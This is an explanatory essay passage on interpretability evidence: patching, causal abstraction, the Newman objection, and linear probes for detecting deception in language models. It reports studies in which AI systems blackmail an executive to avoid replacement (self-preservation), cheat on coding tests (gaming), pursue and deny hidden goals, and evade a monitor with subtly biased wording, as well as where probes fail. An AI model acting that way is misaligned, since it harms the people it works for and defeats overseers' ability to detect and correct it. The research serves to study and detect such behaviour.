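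The result of this example depends on whether the remaining direction is rescaled. Its length is about 0.45, but the patching formula requires a length of 1. Patching along the rescaled direction, about (0, 0.89, 0.45), gives an output of 5 again. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the direction do even worse, but the arithmetic doesn't support this. The misleading direction in this network, (1, 1, 0)/√2, has the same remainder after rescaling, so it also passes. The example therefore shows that the test can miss an illusion, but not that the test with rescaling rejects good directions.

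Their criticism of the GPT-2 experiment is more persuasive. The patch in the feed-forward step made the model prefer the wrong name only 4.2 per cent of the time, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They note that the gap between two scores can halve without changing the model's choice, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several parts of the model share the task, so one part could matter without changing the answer by itself.

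Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and got much the same figures, so the dispute is about interpretation. The feed-forward step may take no part in the task, or it may contain two directions that both carry the information but normally cancel each other out, with patching disturbing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues can't conclusively rule out the second possibility, but they think it less likely because they found a similar direction even after replacing the step's weights with random ones. They also acknowledge that describing the tiny network with rotated axes makes the "illusory" direction look like the real one. Calling a direction illusory therefore assumes that parts such as feed-forward steps are the right units for an explanation.

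Even without settling this, a researcher should not conclude that the model normally uses a direction if patching along it works but patching everything around it doesn't.

### Which evidence supports which claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish three kinds of evidence, based on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. They illustrate them with a model's refusals of harmful requests:

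| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations predict whether the model refuses | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The layer represents or computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | This edit affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the mechanism of refusal, or the edit will work against new attacks |
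| In one run where the model complied, a particular edit would have made it refuse | The edit would have caused refusal in that run | The edit would do the same for other requests |

Researchers can often test the third kind of claim by rerunning the model with the edit, because they can repeat a run exactly. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable when nobody has made the edit.

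Even if changing a direction reliably affects behaviour, that doesn't show what the direction does. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance (changing a part affects the behaviour) from causal role (the operation the part performs). They recommend first stating the proposed operation, then working out what else would be true if the part performed it, including what should stay the same.

Suppose that raising the score along d makes the tidying model deny having deleted the file. The direction might promote denials of any kind, or it might promote false answers. It might also only record that an answer is false, in which case the denial needs some other explanation. To find out, the researcher could raise the score both when the model has deleted the file and when it hasn't:

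| What d does | If the model deleted the file | If it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes denials | It denies deleting it | It denies deleting it |
| Promotes false answers | It denies deleting it | It says it deleted it |
| Only records that an answer is false | Its answer stays the same, but it later calls that answer false | Its answer stays the same, but it later calls that answer false |

She couldn't distinguish a direction for denial from one for false answers using only the case where the model deleted the file. The last row is closest to her original claim that the model represented its denial as false, and it predicts no change in the denial. So if steering changes the answer, that may be evidence for a different state from the one she had in mind.

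### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In one of the most detailed recent studies of this kind, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. They found a direction for each of 171 emotion words:

1. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each word, in which a character feels the emotion. The prompt banned the word itself and its direct synonyms.
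2. They averaged the model's activations over each story, starting from the fiftieth token.
3. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions.
4. They removed patterns that also varied in emotionally neutral dialogues.

The directions respond to more than emotional words. When a user mentioned taking the painkiller Tylenol, the fear score rose as the dose became dangerous, although the rest of the message stayed the same.

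The researchers then tested whether the directions affect what the model does. They asked it to choose between pairs of activities, such as formatting data or helping someone commit fraud, and steered its activations while it read some of the options. Steering towards "blissful" made the model choose those options more often, and steering towards "hostile" made it choose them less often. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated (r = 0.85) with how well each emotion's score had tracked the model's preferences without steering.

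Another test gave the model the role of an email assistant at a company that planned to replace it. The emails revealed that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers used an early version of the model because the final one too often recognised that it was being tested, and then did not attempt blackmail. In one scenario, the early version blackmailed the executive 22 per cent of the time. Adding the "desperate" direction, at 5 per cent of the average length of an activation, raised this to 72 per cent, and subtracting "calm" at the same strength raised it to 66 per cent. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" at that strength reduced it to zero.

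Steering had similar effects on programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when steered strongly away from "desperate" and about 70 per cent when steered strongly towards it. When it cheated, its reasoning was sometimes calm and methodical, with no sign of desperation.

These effects depend on the emotion. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the increase isn't a general effect of unpleasant emotions or of disturbing the activations. Moderate steering towards "angry" increased blackmail, but stronger steering reduced it because the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Someone looking only at the blackmail rate might have thought that extreme anger made the model safer.

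Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model has "functional emotions", meaning that representations of emotion concepts lead it to behave as a person with those emotions might. The steering results are good evidence that the directions affect its behaviour. Their exact role is less clear, since steering towards "desperate" might change how the model judges its situation or only what kind of character it writes.

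The model also uses the same directions for users and fictional characters as for the assistant, and they mostly track whichever emotion matters for the text it is currently processing or about to write. The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state by training a probe on dialogues, including some in which a character hides an emotion. The probe identified the hidden emotion out of 15 possibilities 76 per cent of the time in new dialogues of the same kind. But the ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, so the researchers suspected that it had learned quirks of its training data.

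None of this shows whether the model feels anything. Steering a model towards desperation might well lead to more blackmail whether it felt desperate or felt nothing and only represented how a desperate character would act. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary for general readers, compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. Sofroniew and colleagues say that they don't address subjective experience.

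*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) questions how closely these representations function like emotions. It argues that human emotions have variable neural signatures, unlike the consistent directions found in Claude. It adds that emotions in animals and people reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas Claude's representations only modulate its output. Researchers could test part of this objection by steering a model towards fear and measuring whether it gives more weight to threats elsewhere in the text. A positive result would show that the representation shares another of fear's effects, but a model that felt nothing could also produce that result.

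## Checking whether other states fit the same evidence

An intervention can show that a direction affects a model's behaviour but still leave several possible accounts of what the direction represents. Before accepting one, a researcher needs to know how many others would have passed the same tests. Two mathematical results show that almost any account can pass if the researcher is free to choose how it maps onto what it describes.

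### Knowing only the structure

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we can know only the structure of the parts of the world that we don't perceive. In his sense, two collections have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that a relation holds in one exactly where a matching relation holds in the other. *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928) illustrates this with a group of people. If you draw a dot for each person and join two dots whenever those two people know each other, the dots have the same structure as the group, although being joined by a line is nothing like knowing someone.

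Newman objected that we know very little about the unperceived world if we know only that some relation gives it a certain structure. Such a relation exists for any collection with the right number of members, whatever they are like.

We can prove this for four objects and a chain. A researcher might claim that some relation arranges four of a model's activation patterns, a, b, c and d, in a chain.

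1. Number the places in the chain from 1 to 4. The chain links 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4.
2. Pair the patterns with the places in any order, such as c with 1, a with 2, d with 3 and b with 4.
3. Let R be the relation that links c to a, a to d and d to b, and links nothing else.

R links two patterns exactly when the chain links their places, so R arranges the patterns in a chain. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair the patterns with the places, and each gives a different relation. We can construct such relations for any structure and any collection of the right size, so the researcher has told us only that there are four patterns.

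Newman anticipated the objection that R is just a list of pairs and not a real relation. He imagined four events named a, α, β and γ, and a structure that links a to each of the other three. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" produces that structure, and it isn't just a list. Requiring the relation to be important doesn't help, because we can't judge a relation's importance if we know only which things it links.

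Newman concluded that we must directly know at least one relation among unperceived events. He suggested causal proximity, the relation between events that are next to each other in a causal process. Votsis (2003) recounts in *Is Structure Not Enough?* that Russell soon wrote to Newman and admitted he had been wrong to say we can know only structure. But Landini (2017) argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* that a crucial "not" is missing from the letter's text.

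### What a Ramsey sentence claims

A Ramsey sentence replaces a theory's new terms with variables, which makes it vulnerable to the same objection. In 2004, Ketland, in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*, proved exactly how much such a sentence claims. Call any collection of objects and relations that makes a theory true an interpretation of the theory. The Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has an interpretation that meets two conditions:

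- Its observable part has the same structure as the observable part of the real world.
- It contains as many unobserved objects as the real world does.

Ketland proves that these conditions are enough by pairing the unobserved objects in the interpretation with the real ones and carrying the relations across, as in the chain example. William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman had reached almost the same conclusion in 1985. They thought it was enough for a theory to be consistent and have only true observable consequences, but Ketland showed that a theory can pass that test and still fail the first condition.

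The result depends on which words become variables. Ketland also replaces words for relations between observed and unobserved things. In the small theory about the missing file, reading a log entry "puts the model in" state B. If "puts in" keeps its ordinary causal meaning, as it would for Lewis, only a state that reading the log entry causes can be B. If "puts in" becomes a variable too, anything could be B, including the number 7.

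### Replies to the objection

Some philosophers defend Ramsey sentences by keeping such words fixed. According to the 2023 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), Demopoulos replied in 2011 that the sentence would still add only a claim about how many things there are to the theory's observable content. For a language model, at least, a causal word adds something testable, because researchers can change the log entry and see which activations change.

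Another reply is to restrict the relations that the variables can stand for. *Ramseyfication and theoretical content* (Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi, 2006) discusses several restrictions, including to natural relations and to causal ones. If the relation in the chain example has to be causation, at most one of the 24 arrangements is the actual causal chain, and possibly none is. The claim is then no longer trivial, because it could be false.

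Melia and Saatsi prefer to add phrases such as "it is physically necessary that" to the theory. Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, argues that this works only with the kind of restriction they reject, so their reply may need some notion of natural properties after all. Demopoulos objects that theories can also make significant claims about relations that aren't natural. In practice, someone studying a model faces the difficulty of deciding which properties of the activations count as natural before seeing which ones support her claim.

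Votsis denies that structural knowledge is trivial. You can work out that 133 + 123 = 256 without observing anything, but if you count two heaps of objects together and get 256, you have learned something about the heaps. Similarly, a structure discovered by observation can be informative even though mathematics guarantees that some relation has it.

This is convincing for relations between things we observe. To extend it to unobserved things, Votsis relies on a bridging assumption from Russell, that the relations between causes have the same structure as the relations between their effects. He concedes that this is questionable. Without it, we could not infer anything about a model's internal states from the structure of its answers. Votsis also grants that observation and structure can only narrow down the candidates, and thinks we have to accept that more than one will remain.

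Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, traces the dispute over Newman's objection to two readings of Russell. On one reading, every non-logical term in a theory becomes a variable, and the theory then tells us only how many objects there are. On the other, we know the structure of particular relations, which is far from trivial because it tells us how the objects are related, though not which object is which.

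### Matching an algorithm to a network

Researchers can intervene on a neural network to check claims about its structure, which Russell could not do with the unperceived world. Causal abstraction tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network, then intervene on both. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Atticus Geiger and colleagues propose it as a theoretical foundation for interpreting networks, partly to stop researchers from telling "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings.

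*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with two pairs of items. The correct output is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one does. One possible algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

To test this algorithm, a researcher takes the part of the activation that she has matched with "the left pair matches" and patches it from a source run into a base run. She makes the same swap in the algorithm. With letters as the items, an example would be:

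| Run | Left pair matches | Right pair matches | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: A A B C | Yes | No | No |
| Source: D E F F | No | Yes | No |
| Base with the left value from the source | No | No | Yes |

Both original outputs are "no", so a network that kept its original answer or copied the other input's answer would fail the test. The researcher repeats the swap with many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

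She also needs a rule for matching variables to activations, called an alignment map and written φ. It turns a layer's activation into a new list of numbers of the same length, and it can always be reversed. She assigns some of the new numbers to each variable, swaps those numbers between runs, and then reverses φ to get an activation the network can use.

Each variable corresponds to particular neurons if φ changes nothing, and to particular directions if φ is a rotation, as in the search method that Makelov and colleagues tested on GPT-2. But the definition of causal abstraction requires neither, and φ can itself be a complicated neural network.

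### Any algorithm can fit

Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any reversible function, any algorithm fits any network perfectly under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, for each possible output, there is some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
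- The network solves the task, so it gives the same outputs as the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

The last condition excludes algorithms that give different answers, but it doesn't restrict how an algorithm reaches its answers. Sutter and colleagues consider the conditions reasonable for current networks, though the second and third can fail. The second holds almost surely for transformers with random weights if we ignore rounding.

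To see how the proof works in the example with letters, suppose φ turns the base activation into (1, 1) and the source activation into (2, 2). Each number uniquely identifies its input, so it fixes the value of every variable for that input. The researcher assigns the first number to the left pair and replaces its base value with its source value, which gives (2, 1).

No ordinary input produces (2, 1), so we can still choose which activation φ matches with it. The algorithm's output should now be "yes", and the third condition guarantees that some activation produces "yes", so we choose one of those. If we do this for every combination, the accuracy will be perfect. However, we compared the two pairs ourselves when we built φ, and the network may solve the task in some other way.

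Sutter and colleagues also trained alignment maps to see whether this happens in practice, first on a three-layer network that had learned the task with pairs. When the maps were rotations, accuracy for this algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer kept the two comparisons separate there. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached over 80 per cent accuracy even when the network had random weights.

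The exception was an algorithm that starts by storing a copy of the first item. Its accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that φ was too small, because the activations did seem to contain the item. The theorem guarantees that a suitable φ exists, but not that training will find it.

They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on working out whether John gave the milk to Mary. The algorithm's one internal variable recorded whether the two names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. The two smallest models never learned the task, yet a non-linear φ achieved perfect accuracy in models of every size when their weights were random. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer φ fitted it almost perfectly from the start of training.

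These experiments go beyond the theorem, because a random network doesn't solve the task and so violates its last condition. They show that a perfect score may reflect what φ has learned rather than anything the language model has learned, even when the test intervenes on the activations. Hewitt and Liang found the same problem with powerful probes, which could learn random tags almost as well as real ones.

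Rotations did better in this respect. Their accuracy on the largest model rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training. But rotations sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task, and Sutter and colleagues could not turn the intuition that rotations are more trustworthy into a formal argument. They call the problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only rotations may miss information that the network encodes in some other way, and one who allows any φ can make almost anything fit.

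A better reason to reject some maps is that they fail on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained φ on some names and tested it on others, accuracy was low. The φ in the proof has the right output for every combination built into it, but a trained φ that has only memorised its examples has no such output for a new name. Anyone who reports a good fit should therefore say how different the test inputs were from the training inputs.

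### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose networks small enough that they could count the explanations. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for this checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another algorithm can check whether the first is 1 and the second isn't, or the reverse. Both produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

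They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that could compute the right outputs on their own, and found 85 that did so perfectly. For each circuit, they listed every consistent way to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as "and" and "or". This gave an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that matched its variables. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. Altogether, this tiny network had 45,702 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

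As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match. Méloux and colleagues found that selecting for simplicity did not single out one explanation either.

Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect levelled off after four gates. A network that has to do more with the same neurons can support fewer alternative explanations, so a large language model might have fewer explanations for each behaviour than its size suggests. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may be different,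 but think that anyone who expects the problem of multiple explanations to go away at scale has to show why.

The totals may make the conflict look larger than it is. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. If the network runs that algorithm in both parts, both explanations could be correct.

### How far the two results are alike

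Newman's objection and the theorem about alignment maps both rely on the freedom to choose a link after learning what it has to connect, and to build it piece by piece so that it always fits. The remaining requirements are a match with observed behaviour and a condition on size. For Ketland, the observable part must match the world and there must be the right number of unobserved objects. For Sutter and colleagues, the network must solve the task and have room for the algorithm's variables, although their theorem also needs the conditions on activations.

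Philosophers respond to this problem by restricting the relations to natural or causal ones, and researchers similarly restrict φ to rotations. Both need a reason to think the restriction keeps the right candidates and excludes the wrong ones.

The analogy fails because we know the causal structure of a network. Its weights determine exactly how each activation depends on earlier ones, and a researcher can change any of these values and observe the effect. Newman thought Russell would have to know a causal relation directly, and here the researcher does. If she claims that four specific activation patterns form a causal chain, she can change the first and see whether the second changes.

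But she can know how the numbers affect one another without knowing what they represent. If her claim is about a variable such as "the left pair matches", she has to use φ to specify which function of the activations counts as that variable. This choice reintroduces the freedom that Newman identified.

An alignment map also has to work on inputs that weren't used to construct it, and the maps for the name task failed on new names. Newman's relation can't fail this way, because it is a list that covers a fixed collection and there are no new cases to test.

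### Underspecification and overdetermination

Several explanations can pass the same tests for two reasons. One is underspecification, where the hypothesis specifies so little that many states satisfy it, including some unrelated to the behaviour. Examples are the digit detector that satisfied contrast-consistent search, the two dictionaries that fitted the same activations, and the planners that produced the same choice from opposite rewards. The other is overdetermination, where the model contains several states or parts that are each enough to produce the behaviour.

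The remedy for underspecification is a narrower hypothesis. The claim that some function of the activations encodes whether the model deleted the file excludes very little. Before looking at the results, the researcher could instead commit to a single direction in layer 30, found from conversations about moved files, and predict that it will also work for deleted files, a test most rival explanations would fail.

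More interventions of the same kind would not help her if φ were unrestricted. The theorem covers every combination of swaps whose values come from runs on real inputs, so a suitable φ would pass all of them.

Overdetermination calls for richer interventions, such as disabling a part together with its possible backup. Suppose the model now admits that it deleted the file. One part of it carries this information from the log, and another carries it from the command that the model ran. The researcher silences each part alone and then both together:

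| What she silences | If only the log part matters | If only the command part matters | If either part is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log part | It stops admitting it | It still admits it | It still admits it |
| The command part | It still admits it | It stops admitting it | It still admits it |
| Both parts | It stops admitting it | It stops admitting it | It stops admitting it |

Silencing only the log part would not distinguish the last two possibilities. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible, because 20 parts give more than a million combinations. Testing all pairs takes only 190 experiments, but would miss a group of three parts in which any one can make up for the loss of the other two.

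Confusing the two problems can lead her to the wrong remedy. If the model does carry the information in two places, narrowing the hypothesis to allow only one would rule out the truth. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for leaving part of a network out of an explanation. A researcher who describes only the log part would therefore have to test whether the command part could do the same job.

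### Whether prediction and control are enough

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which it may not matter that an explanation isn't unique, because we can judge it by whether it helps us predict and control the model. Their example is classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions, so physicists can calculate an orbit without deciding between them. Méloux and colleagues interpret part of Wu and colleagues' reply to Makelov and colleagues as a pragmatic defence of directions that predict and control behaviour, whether or not they describe the model's normal mechanism.

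This pragmatic view is persuasive when rival explanations agree about every case that matters, as the two formulations of mechanics do because they are mathematically equivalent in ordinary problems. But explanations of a network may agree only on the tests already run. In the name task, the alignment maps predicted the effects of swaps well for familiar names but badly for new ones, so they fell short even by the pragmatic standard. Someone who cares only about prediction therefore still has a reason to look for rival explanations and test them where they disagree.

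Whether prediction and control are enough also depends on what the developer wants. Suppose lowering the score along d stops the tidying model's false denials. The direction might track the model's own lying, or it might track the lying clerk in the story, whose example the model is following. If the developer only wants to stop the denials in this folder, she doesn't need to know which explanation is correct. If she wants to know whether deleting the story would also stop them, she does, and she can find out by deleting the story.

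The employee who asks whether the model lied can't answer her question while both explanations remain possible, even if she can control the model's answers. Only one explanation implies that the model represented its own denial as false.

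## Carrying a result from test cases to real use

The researcher's direction d comes from instructed lies, but nobody instructed the model to lie about the missing file. She has to assume that both kinds of lie involve the same state and that the state has the same sign in both, so that a score above 4 still separates lies from honest answers.

Either assumption can fail on its own. A model told to lie may only be playing a role, which may not involve the same state as lying unprompted. Or the state may be the same, but an unprompted lie in the middle of a long task may raise the score only to 3, so she would mistake it for an honest answer. Testing d on more instructed lies would not reveal either failure.

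Deception is a good case for studying this problem because developers want detectors that work on deployed models, where nobody has labelled the lies.

### Linear probes for strategic deception

In "Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes" (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on simple examples of dishonesty and tested them on more elaborate ones. For one probe, they placed the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after one to be dishonest, then fitted a logistic regression to the activations for these statements, leaving out the last five tokens of each. For another, they used short scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

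In one test, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, which gives it a chance to lie.

Researchers often summarise such results by the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random deceptive response above a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) gives the AUROC of these probes as 0.96 to 0.999 on a 70-billion-parameter model.

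Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported detecting at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Cooney repeated the work and found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of single tokens, pooled across all responses. The method described in the paper first averages the scores within each response. With the threshold set that way, detection on the role-play test fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent.

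A high AUROC can hide this kind of weakness because it doesn't depend on a threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 per cent of the deceptive runs at a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, but only 18.9 per cent at a 1 per cent rate. Even a 1 per cent rate would mean 10,000 false alarms in a million honest messages.

That probe also read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash while it processed transcripts written by another model, Gemini. The probe can't have detected the internal state of Gemini, which made the false statements, so its success must come from information a reader could get from the transcripts.

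### From instructed to spontaneous deception

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two kinds of deception in Llama 3.1 70B. In the instructed cases, the prompt told the model to deceive or to be honest. In the spontaneous cases, the scenario gave the model a reason to deceive but no instruction to, and another language model judged whether it had deceived.

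The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, so they were related but far from identical. Probes trained on spontaneous deception classified 98.0 per cent of the instructed cases correctly, averaged over deceptive and honest responses. The best probe trained on instructed deception classified 89.3 per cent of the spontaneous cases correctly, compared with 93.4 per cent for a probe trained on spontaneous deception.

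This loss is fairly small, but the loss was much larger when the probe had to tell fabrication from omission. A probe trained on instructed examples correctly labelled only 16.4 per cent of spontaneous fabrications and 39.3 per cent of spontaneous omissions. The results support training on spontaneous deception where possible, though they come from one model and from scenarios that another model wrote.

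Instructed examples can also teach a probe to detect something other than dishonesty. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist who thinks the Moon landing was staged. In the first test, the true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and the false ones followed the character's prompt. The Goldowsky-Dill probe trained on instructed statements had an AUROC of 0.862. This fell to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing, when both answers followed the character's prompt. The probe had apparently relied on the difference between the prompts.

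Another test used questions where the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer followed it. In one, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, and the two answers were "(13)" and "[11]". On these questions the same probe had an AUROC of 0.170, meaning it usually rated the correct answer as more dishonest.

The researchers then trained a new probe on data in which true answers sometimes disobey an instruction. Its AUROC was 0.976 when both answers followed the character's prompt. But a probe can still fail after passing every test anyone has thought of. On Gemma 4, one of Cooney's probes separated truth almost perfectly from obedience and two other alternatives, but its AUROC was 0.171 when the answers shared a character's prompt.

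Deception probes may have no single state to find. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the system prompt used to train them explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in their performance. Choosing the best single probe raised the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best one for each type of deception, with hindsight, raised it by 0.108. Someone who knows which type to expect can get some of that benefit, but their probe may miss a type they didn't expect.

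### A larger dataset and harder tests

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained more powerful probes on 163,016 transcripts of many kinds. Their probes read several layers, and the largest ones also combine information across tokens. The probes look for knowing falsehoods, meaning statements that the model believes are false, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone. The researchers count a model as believing a statement if at least one of these holds:

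- The context contains clear evidence for it, such as the output of a tool.
- The model gives that answer when it is under no pressure, and there is a pressure or incentive that would be expected to make it say otherwise.
- The model did well in training that it could not have done well in without learning the statement.

Nearly all the training transcripts rely on evidence in the context or on well-known facts, because people can label such transcripts without studying the particular model.

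The researchers tested the probes on AI agents with an ordinary job and a hidden side task. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the best probe on one large agent also caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a monitor using another large model.

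These are strong results, but the agents were following instructions to pursue the side task. The researchers also set each threshold on the test data itself, so the false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is guaranteed only on that data, not in real use. In one set of tests, they had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task", because vaguer questions caused false alarms in long runs. A developer who doesn't know what an agent might be hiding can't always ask such a specific question.

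Researchers can use models with hidden goals to test whether a method detects lies that a reader of the transcript can't identify. Cooney trained models to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it, and the AUROC of the Goldowsky-Dill method fell from 0.91 on instructed lies to 0.75 on these denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested seven of these models and one of their own, and their probes exceeded an AUROC of 0.90 on five of the eight. In one comparison, two models gave the same denial, but only one was lying. With the models' reasoning removed, a probe caught 94 per cent of the lies with 3 per cent false alarms.

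Part of this signal was available without a probe. The researchers also asked the models whether they had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of an admission and a denial. Across the eight models, the median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe.

The failures are harder to interpret. One model secretly promoted a cloud company to business customers but behaved normally with free users. The probe flagged 94 per cent of the model's denials of this goal to business customers, but only 2 per cent of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model might, in a sense, believe it has no hidden goal when talking to free users. The probe could equally have missed a lie. Anyone who explains a miss this way needs evidence about the model's belief that doesn't come from the probe, because otherwise no result could count against the probe.

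Some production systems already use activation probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite work by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues on production-grade defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. People can often tell that a request is harmful by reading it, so developers can label examples without knowing what the model believes, which they would need to know to label lies.

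### Why deception is hard to label

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack the examples they need to test whether a detector works. The paper is about strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. To label an example as strategic deception, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

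Misleading behaviour can be a reflex, like an opossum playing dead whenever it feels threatened, or it can depend on what the deceiver expects others to think, as when a poker player bluffs. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that developers rewarded for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities and penalised for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this or simply acquired a habit of harsher wording. One way to find out is to change what the other party knows and see whether the behaviour changes.

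A model asked to deceive may also be writing fiction. One prompt in MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a scene in which the agent snaps to attention before giving his false assurance. The reply is dishonest by MASK's rules, but a novelist who wrote the same scene would not be deceiving anyone. The trading-bot test has the same ambiguity because the model is playing a bot called Alpha.

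A prompt can even change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and it then claimed to be Qwen. It was very hard to make it drop this claim, whereas after a MASK prompt, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. The model might have just been obeying the prompt, but "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same lasting effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the original prompt had probably changed the model's belief about itself. If so, its answer was sincere, although a researcher might label it a lie because it contradicts what Gemini says elsewhere.

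Researchers can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety and infer its beliefs from its actions. But they may know neither the beliefs nor the desires of a language model, the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described for inferences from choices.

### Ways around the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues examine five workarounds. One is to detect known falsehoods and ignore intent, as Hollinsworth and colleagues do. Falsehoods are easier to produce and label, and a strategic deceiver will often have to state some. But the researcher still needs to know what the model believes, and it is unclear whether a line of fiction counts as a falsehood. In their study of role-play, von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. This definition gives clear labels, but a detector that follows them should also flag a wizard's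 lines in a story. Haralambiev found that probes trained on knowing deceit can miss a model that believes its harmful conduct is right.

Researchers can also take their labels from the model's written reasoning. When a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is usually clear. But deception that leaves no written trace would be labelled honest in the test set. If 60 out of 100 deceptive responses came with a written plan, a detector that responded only to such plans would catch every response labelled deceptive and appear perfect, but it would miss the other 40.

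Researchers can also train a belief into a model, so that they know what the belief is. But the training may not work, especially if the belief is implausible. Cooney tested models trained to believe that their user was a woman or a man by giving them tasks such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. An earlier model, trained to believe that its user was a woman, still assumed a man 23 per cent of the time. Cooney's own models used the intended gender in 60 per cent of cases when built on one base model and 78 per cent when built on another.

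Cooney points out that such checks are also circular. Showing that a model holds a belief it denies is a form of lie detection, so the test set can only include lies that some method already detects. Cooney confirmed the models' beliefs from their written reasoning, which partly explains why a detector that read the reasoning did best.

Studying deception in ordinary use avoids artificial scenarios, and agents' actions can conflict with what they say. A log showing that the tidying model ran a command to delete the file is better evidence about what it represented than anything it says. But real cases have more possible explanations, including habits learned in training. In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought that models might not yet deceive strategically in natural settings. By October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues could cite several incidents in which autonomous agents had tried to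 mislead people. Researchers now have more cases to study, but each still needs a label.

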